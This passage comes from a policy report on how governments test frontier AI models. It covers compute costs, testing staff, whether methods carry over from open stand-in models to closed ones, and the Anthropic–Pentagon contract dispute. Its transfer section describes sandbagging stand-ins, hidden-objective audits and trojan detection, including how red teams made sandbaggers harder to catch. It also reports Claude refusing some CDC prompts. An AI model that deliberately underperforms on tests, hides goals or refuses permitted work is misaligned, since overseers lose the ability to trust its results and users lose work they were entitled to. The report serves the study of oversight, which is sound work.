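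The Swiss team published Apertus's code, checkpoints from different stages of training, and scripts for reproducing the training data. These let a tester do things that are impossible with a closed model, such as searching the training data for a test question to see whether a high score came from memory, or comparing checkpoints to find out when a skill appeared. The team also added artificial texts to the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, which makes Apertus partly a stand-in model.

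The US government's efforts focus more on science. Argonne National Laboratory has been developing AuroraGPT, a group of models for researchers, on its Aurora supercomputer. In November 2025, an executive order launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' data and computers to train scientific models. Such a model might help an agency write difficult test questions about chemistry, but the agency would learn little from it about the abilities of a commercial model trained on different data for other purposes.

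The British project is commercial, with public backing. On 8 June 2026 the start-up Cosine announced a coalition to design Lumen Sovereign, a model for banks, defence companies and other regulated businesses. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reported that each partner had signed a memorandum of understanding on the model's uses, security and governance. The government supports the project through its £500 million Sovereign AI programme, and the model is to be trained on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol.

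Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) calls the planned model "fully sovereign", but Cosine does not seem to be training it from scratch. It plans to "upcycle" an established mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token. Upcycling usually means enlarging an existing model and training it further. Cosine does not name the starting model. If the starting weights come from abroad, the finished model may contain flaws introduced there, which is the danger TrojAI studied. Cosine plans to finish in late 2026 and to let customers run the model on their own machines, disconnected from the internet. It does not list UK AISI among its partners.

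### What it costs to train a national model

The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, so the total is six. For the larger Apertus model this gives

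6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more. The rule leaves out some of the computation, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

The main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), not counting failures and restarts. The Swiss team thinks a repeat would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the repeat would cost almost $18 million, more than CAISI's allocation for a year.

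Cosine has 500,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, about a twelfth of what the main Apertus run used. If it uses the chips as efficiently as the Swiss did, it can perform about 5.6 × 10^23 operations. That would be far too few to train a competitive large model from scratch, which is a good reason to start from an existing one.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed how much computing its models take to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations each. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many took "considerably less" and that the total includes training after the first stage. Vladimir Nesov replied that the Mythos and Fable models could still have taken more, since the statement covers only "most"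 models.

Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 15 times as much computing as Apertus did. At the efficiency of the Swiss run, that would be about 89 million GPU-hours, or almost a year on all 10,752 chips of Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. That is a lot for a national research centre, but possible for a rich country. Many Claude models needed fewer than 10^26 operations, so the gap in computing is smaller for those.

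The gap in ability has other causes. The formula covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Doing this well requires suitable tasks, reliable automatic scoring and a lot of experience, which a larger supercomputer does not provide.

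The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, appeared. For models without such reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. Reinforcement learning does not explain the whole difference, because developers also improved their data and spent more on computing over the same period.

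Two teams can also use the same amount of computing in the first stage and get models of different quality, because one has better data or a more efficient design. In small-scale trials, the Swiss team's changes to the design and training method improved efficiency by 30–40%. A company with years of such improvements, most of them secret, gets more from the same amount of computing. The Swiss team also chose to exclude data that its owners did not want used and to serve many languages. These are reasonable aims for a public model, but they do not make it better at hacking.

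A model can fall below California's legal threshold of 10^26 training operations and still be among the most capable in the world. An agency that used training compute to choose which models to test would therefore miss some of those it most needed to test.

### Software, computers and people

Every test needs software to send tasks to a model, record what happens and score the result. UK AISI wrote a program called Inspect to do this and released it as open-source software in May 2024. In Inspect, a test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. In the server test, the dataset would hold the instruction and the correct string, the solver would let the model use a command line to attempt the task, and the scorer would check whether it returned the string. The model is a separate setting, so testers can try out the test on an open-weight model and switch to the closed one when access begins, which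 saves time if an agency has only a week of access. Other governments can run the same test with the same software, although they still need to agree on the tools and the number of attempts.

Testing takes far less computing than training. NIST ran the whole TrojAI competition on a single machine with six chips, which it later replaced with four newer ones. The largest sandbagging models in the auditing game had 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on two large chips. Long hacking tests and searches for rare behaviour need more computing, but they are small jobs for a national supercomputer.

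Britain is investing heavily in AI computing. *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (Blackman, 2026) describes a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK Sovereign AI Fund offers start-ups investment and up to a million GPU-hours. The 500,000 GPU-hours that Cosine received would occupy all of Isambard-AI's roughly 5,400 chips for about four days. The government promised UK AISI priority use of the national computers when it launched the institute in 2023.

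The Edinburgh machine alone costs roughly twelve times UK AISI's annual budget of about $80 million. CAISI's budget is an eighth of that, or about $10 million. If CAISI spent it all on staff, at an assumed $250,000 a person including overheads, it could employ 40 people and would have nothing left for computing. UK AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office's 36 evaluators have to deal with every large developer that sells in the EU.

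A large project like Apertus needs many specialists. The Swiss report lists a core team of 17 and 70 other contributors, more than twice as many people as the AI Office's unit. Much of their work was unglamorous, such as tracing erratic slowdowns to a fault in a chip driver. People who have worked on a training run can ask a company better questions about its own, and for a testing agency that experience may be more useful than the model.

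Technical staff are expensive. UK AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered them between £65,000 and £145,000 (a little under $200,000) a year, and the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers that year commonly started at around $300,000, before any shares. These salaries are more than a year old, and shares in a successful AI company can make the gap much larger.

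An agency can offset some of this with interesting work, since few other employers let a researcher test unreleased models from several rival companies. It can also use outside experts. TrojAI paid university and company teams to build its detectors, and UK AISI shared its auditing games with outside researchers. But these experts leave when a project ends, and the agency still needs permanent staff who can judge their work.

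### Which findings carry over to a closed model

An agency might build a stand-in model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests, and find a method that exposes the sandbagging. If the agency then gets two weeks with a closed model, it can run the method there as long as the developer grants the same access the agency had to its own model. It is much less certain that the method will work as well.

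The best evidence for transfer comes from fine-tuning. In the auditing game, fine-tuning on one worked example restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Che and colleagues also used fine-tuning to recover dangerous knowledge that others had tried to remove from a small model. These experiments used different ways of hiding a skill and models of very different sizes, which suggests that a little training often restores a hidden skill. However, the main models in both studies came from Meta's Llama family, so the studies are less independent than they look. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden skills may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags for reasons of its own.

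Some evidence also comes from a closed model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden goal into a version of one of the company's Claude models and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could use the model only through an API and had no access to its training data, failed. This supports the idea that methods developed on open models can work on closed ones if testers get the access those methods need.

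The strongest evidence against transfer comes from the auditing games. Reading transcripts and varying prompts mostly worked in the practice game, where the red team made simple sandbaggers. The same methods failed in the final game because the red team had prepared its models more carefully. Because the methods' success varied so much between two sets of stand-in models from the same institute, a good result on either set is weak evidence that they would work on another developer's model. Methods also transferred poorly in TrojAI, where detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and weight analysis got worse as models grew.

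An agency learns more when a testing method fails on its own models than when it succeeds. If a method cannot find a flaw that the agency's own staff planted, a clean result from that method on a closed model should not reassure anyone. But a red team that sets out to deceive may create flaws that are harder to find than those produced by ordinary training. The red team in the auditing game directly trained its models to underperform, so they never had to reason about it in writing. Testers might notice a real sandbagging model if it planned its deception in its visible reasoning.

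Error rates are especially hard to carry over from tests to real use because, as with the nuclear classifier, the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI test, where half of the models have trojans, 10% of its alarms would be false. If only one in 1,000 models on the market had a trojan, more than 99% would be false.

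The level of danger measured on a stand-in is even weaker evidence about a closed model. The red team could make Cedar look as weak as it liked, so Cedar's score reflects its makers' choices. Even ordinary models of similar size differ too widely to estimate one's score from another's. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tried human-written jailbreaks on several models with about 70 billion weights. The jailbreaks worked 42% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.3, 36% on Apertus and 10% on the Chinese model Qwen2.5.

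Open-weight models also trail closed ones, and a stand-in built from one starts with the same lag. The AI Security Institute estimates the gap in hacking at four to seven months. The gap may be larger for the models companies use internally. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above the company's best public model.

An agency can still learn a good deal about its own testing from a stand-in. If a stand-in can hack into the server when given the password but scores zero on the agency's test, the agency knows that its test can miss a hacking skill. The agency can also try a method on increasingly large stand-ins and, if the method weakens as they grow, drop it before using scarce access time on it.

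The most convincing check would use the closed model itself. The developer could make several copies, have an independent team plant a flaw in some of them, and let the agency search them all without knowing which had been altered. This would show how often the agency's method finds that kind of flaw in that model, though not how often it would find a flaw that nobody planted. Developers that already prepare special versions for testers could probably do this, and it would cost far less than building a national model. But the copies would have to stay on the developer's machines, and the agency would need access to fine-tuning or activations to use its better methods, which is deeper access than most companies now give.

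## Depending on the companies one examines

In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, or up to $100 million a year on average. CAISI, which tests the models of Anthropic and its rivals, has $10 million a year. A government that buys on this scale has a larger stake in the purchase than in the test, and it may also be helping the same company sell abroad.

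### Customer, examiner and promoter

The US Commerce Department houses CAISI and also runs a programme to export American AI. The administration wants allies to adopt an "American AI technology stack", as TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* explains. If CAISI reported that an American model was easy to misuse, it could hurt sales that the same department was trying to win. A report on a weak Chinese model has the opposite effect. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on American closed models but still publishes them on Chinese models. Officials gave a different reason for the pause, but one would expect this pattern from a department that both tests AI models and promotes American AI exports.

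In February 2025 Britain's science department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. On the same day it renamed UK AISI, which tests Claude. That July the department signed a similar agreement with OpenAI. Ministers who have just praised a company as a partner may not welcome a report that their own testers got past its safeguards, but UK AISI has published such results.

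Being a customer can help a government examine a model, because a ministry can refuse to pay until testers have examined it. This is simpler than asking the company for a favour. But once the ministry has given the model to thousands of staff, a bad result means admitting a mistake and paying for a replacement. Owning part of the company would make this conflict of interest worse, because the government could lose money whenever its own testers delayed a release. RUSI notes that President Trump and other officials have favoured taking shares in AI companies, as the US government did with the chipmaker Intel.

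### The contract and the two disputed uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

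Anthropic's contract let the Department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target by itself. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

The argument began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's new platform for AI assistants. The Department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Department switch suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered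 officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

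Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

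The president's order affected agencies that tested Claude as well as those that used it. The National Nuclear Security Administration had tested whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It paused work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March. It is not clear whether CAISI's tests of Claude also stopped.

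### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The Department later backed away from this argument, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Department has installed it, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter the next version.

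Testers would struggle to rule that out, because the TrojAI programme found no dependable way to detect hidden triggers in large language models. But every supplier's model has the same problem, and the Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Michael does not seem to have regarded Anthropic as a saboteur, since he wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

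The Department had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. It won the first but lost the second by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | San Francisco district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
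| Why the Department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Result | Against the designation, the boycott by contractors and most of the agency bans | The Department may exclude Claude from its own supply chain |

The judges drew different conclusions from similar evidence. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, pointed out that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, cited refusals to government users as one reason to doubt that Claude would perform when needed. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Katsas wrote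 that a dispute over whether the contract barred this use had left the Department unsure that Claude would work as intended, while Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object.

Lin's view of the motive fits Michael's email better. But the law in the Washington case is broader, which may partly explain why the courts differed. Both courts accepted that the Department could choose another supplier.

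Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

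Supporters of the Department think it needs to know a tool will work before relying on it. At the May hearing, the Department's lawyer said Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

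In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by early December. If both rulings stand, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

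### What a supplier can refuse, and what refusing costs

A supplier can limit what a government does with its product, even when the use is legal and the customer is the Pentagon. How much this matters depends on whether the customer has an alternative. The Pentagon had one within hours, but moving its work took much longer. In September, it expected to have all classified AI work off Claude by October, about seven months after Hegseth's announcement, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The lawsuits may have slowed the move.

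An examiner can't switch to another company's model the way other government users can. A ministry in a dispute with Anthropic can write its letters with OpenAI's model, but an examiner who wants to know whether Claude can break into a server has to test Claude.

A government can also punish a supplier, and that company and its rivals will remember this when officials ask for "voluntary" access. Executive Order 14409 came three months after the designation, and the NSA, which runs much of the scheme, is part of the Defense Department. TechTarget warns that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts.

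Anthropic kept cooperating during the dispute. In April, a month after suing, it briefed officials on its new Mythos model, gave government partners access and paid for some of the work. It may have wanted to repair the relationship, or it may have thought the government needed to know about the model.

The dispute also shows that a company can refuse and survive. Anthropic won a temporary court order 17 days after suing. In an April order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Washington court cited Amodei's statement that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, as well as evidence that the refusal had been good for business. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures returned in full.

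A smaller developer might not survive such a fight. Even a large one would probably not start it over a month of testing, which is a much smaller concession than giving up a principle. Cooperation with CAISI and the NSA is therefore weak evidence that developers welcome government tests. It is also weak evidence of how they would treat a country that buys less from them and cannot punish them.

### Free computing, borrowed engineers and new jobs

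Companies also supply much of what testers work with. After the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic promised American officials technical staff to work with the testers and computing power for the tests. In 2025 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, offered up to £5 million in cloud credits to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research led by UK AISI. Because the fund supports outside research, Amazon gained no direct say over the institute's own tests. But a testing team that relied on a developer's credits would have to ask the developer for more whenever it wanted to repeat a surprising result.

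An agency can usually pay for small tests itself. It could accept credits for expensive tests, such as searches for rare behaviour, if the company committed the full amount before testing began and could not withdraw it.

An engineer on loan from the developer can explain why a model keeps sending badly formatted commands, which might save the testers days. The engineer might also steer them away from a known weakness, or tell colleagues which tasks the agency uses. The agency can let visiting engineers repair the software but not choose the tasks or see the scores before the testers have finalized them. It should record every change the engineers make.

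People move between government and the AI companies in both directions. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly led the US institute when it signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and joined Anthropic the following year. Rishi Sunak, who launched the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them.

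The movement of staff between AI companies and government testing agencies is useful because people who have trained frontier models know where the problems are likely to be. However, testers who hope for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it, and those who still own its shares stand to gain from a good result. There is no public evidence that either motive has changed a finding.

An agency could require new staff to sell their shares in developers, as the British government asked Ian Hogarth to do when he became the first head of what is now UK AISI. It could also bar them from working on a former employer's models for a year. A longer ban would be safer but harder to apply, since few people have experience at these companies, which pay much more than the government. Restrictions on later jobs would also be hard to apply, because some candidates would refuse the public post.

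### Assistants built in-house and then bought

In June 2024 the US Air Force released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that its research laboratory had built for the military's unclassified network. Staff could use it to summarise documents, draft text and write code. The Air Force said it was not committing to any one model or supplier. In 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks over concerns about data security.

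The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, starting with Google's Gemini, and the Air Force retired NIPRGPT at about the same time. One commercial platform for the whole Department was probably easier to maintain than several experiments, and it offered better models. But the Department now needed a company's agreement on how staff could use the assistant. Anthropic and the Department fell out over GenAI.mil.

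A government can own part of the system without building a model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, runs USAi, a platform that offers several companies' models. After the president's order, GSA announced that it would immediately suspend every Anthropic model, and staff could still use the others. A government that owns the platform can easily replace a supplier, but it can just as easily remove one from many agencies at once for a bad reason.

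Staff who have built an in-house assistant can also judge a supplier's claims better than staff who have only signed a contract, because they have connected a model to government files, watched it fail and dealt with the complaints. If the builders leave when the commercial product arrives, the government loses some of its ability to examine that product.

### Why governments buy anyway

Commercial models are usually better than anything a government could make or download. The Department was still trying to reach an agreement with Anthropic after calling the company a threat, which suggests it badly wanted the model.

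Buying is also cheap at first. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1, and OpenAI made agencies a similar offer. Training even a modest national model costs millions of dollars. But these prices are introductory, and a supplier can raise them once an agency relies on the product.

Governments can also start using a commercial model almost at once. Anthropic announced its programme for Mythos on 7 April 2026, and according to press reports from around the middle of that month, the NSA and NASA were already deploying the model. An agency that waited for a national model equally good at finding software flaws would leave its networks exposed. For most office work, the benefits of buying probably outweigh the risk of losing a supplier. The balance is different for a weapons system, or for a testing agency that has to publish unwelcome results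 about its supplier.

### Remedies and their costs

Buying from several companies protects an agency best when it can switch between them quickly. The agency has to pay for extra security approvals and tests, and prompts that work well with one model may need rewriting for another. It also needs suppliers with different terms, because a second contract doesn't help if every company adopts the same restriction or one government order covers them all.

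A company can install a closed model on the government's own systems. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down the Claude models on the Defense Department's systems, so it could not have switched them off as it did its public service in June 2026. However, an installed model does not improve. Anthropic replaces old models with newly trained ones, and it released two successors to Mythos 5 within five months. A government in a dispute with its supplier would keep a working model but fall behind as newer ones came out.

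Contracts can provide access to models for testing as well as use. The Department and its cloud suppliers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The tests mainly compare the model's behaviour on realistic tasks with that of earlier models and people, so they may miss dangers outside the Department's work. A broader contract could give a public testing institute each new version 20 business days before staff start using it, along with a version without safeguards. It could also let the institute publish its main findings.

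Hegseth's January order shows that a large buyer can demand the same clause in every AI contract. A small country would have less success alone and might do better by buying jointly with others. An AI company may charge more for the extra work.

For continuity, the contract could require the supplier to keep the old version running for six months after either side ends the agreement. But no contract can fully protect a foreign customer from the supplier's own government. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services. That promise is worth having, but even Anthropic's quick victory in San Francisco took 17 days, and the Washington court refused to suspend the designation.

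An open-weight model is a good fallback because nobody can withdraw a copy that an agency has already downloaded. An agency could keep one installed and run its most important tasks on it every few months to check that switching would work. The agency would still depend on somebody else for the next version. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A national model avoids this dependence only if the country can afford to keep training new ones, and the government then has to examine its own product.

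The most direct way to protect the test is to separate testers from buyers. Testers could have their own budget, report to a legislature and decide for themselves what to publish. The Government Accountability Office, which has tested commercial chatbots, works for Congress rather than the departments that buy AI. A separate body has to build its own technical staff, and it may have less influence over a company than a ministry with a large contract. CAISI has moved away from this separation, since its staff now report informally to the White House.

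| Remedy | Capability | Cost | Control | Independence of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Frontier | Moderate: more approvals and testing | Can switch, but moving may take months | Little change, since each model needs its own test |
| Closed model on government systems | Frontier at first, then ages | High | Supplier cannot switch it off, but contract limits remain | Better: supplier cannot see the questions |
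| Terms on testing and continuity | Frontier | Low to write, but may raise the price | Good while the contract lasts | Better if testers may publish |
| Open-weight fallback | Months behind | Low to moderate | Nobody can withdraw it | Strong for that model, little help with closed ones |
| National model | Usually further behind | Very high | Strongest | Free of foreign companies, but the government tests its own product |
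| Testers separate from buyers | No change | Low to moderate | No change | Strongest |

A testing agency with little money should probably start with contract terms and separation from the ministry that buys the model. The ministry can write the testers' access into its contract but have no say over what they report. The company then risks losing the sale if it shuts the testers out, and the officials who chose the model cannot hold back a bad result.
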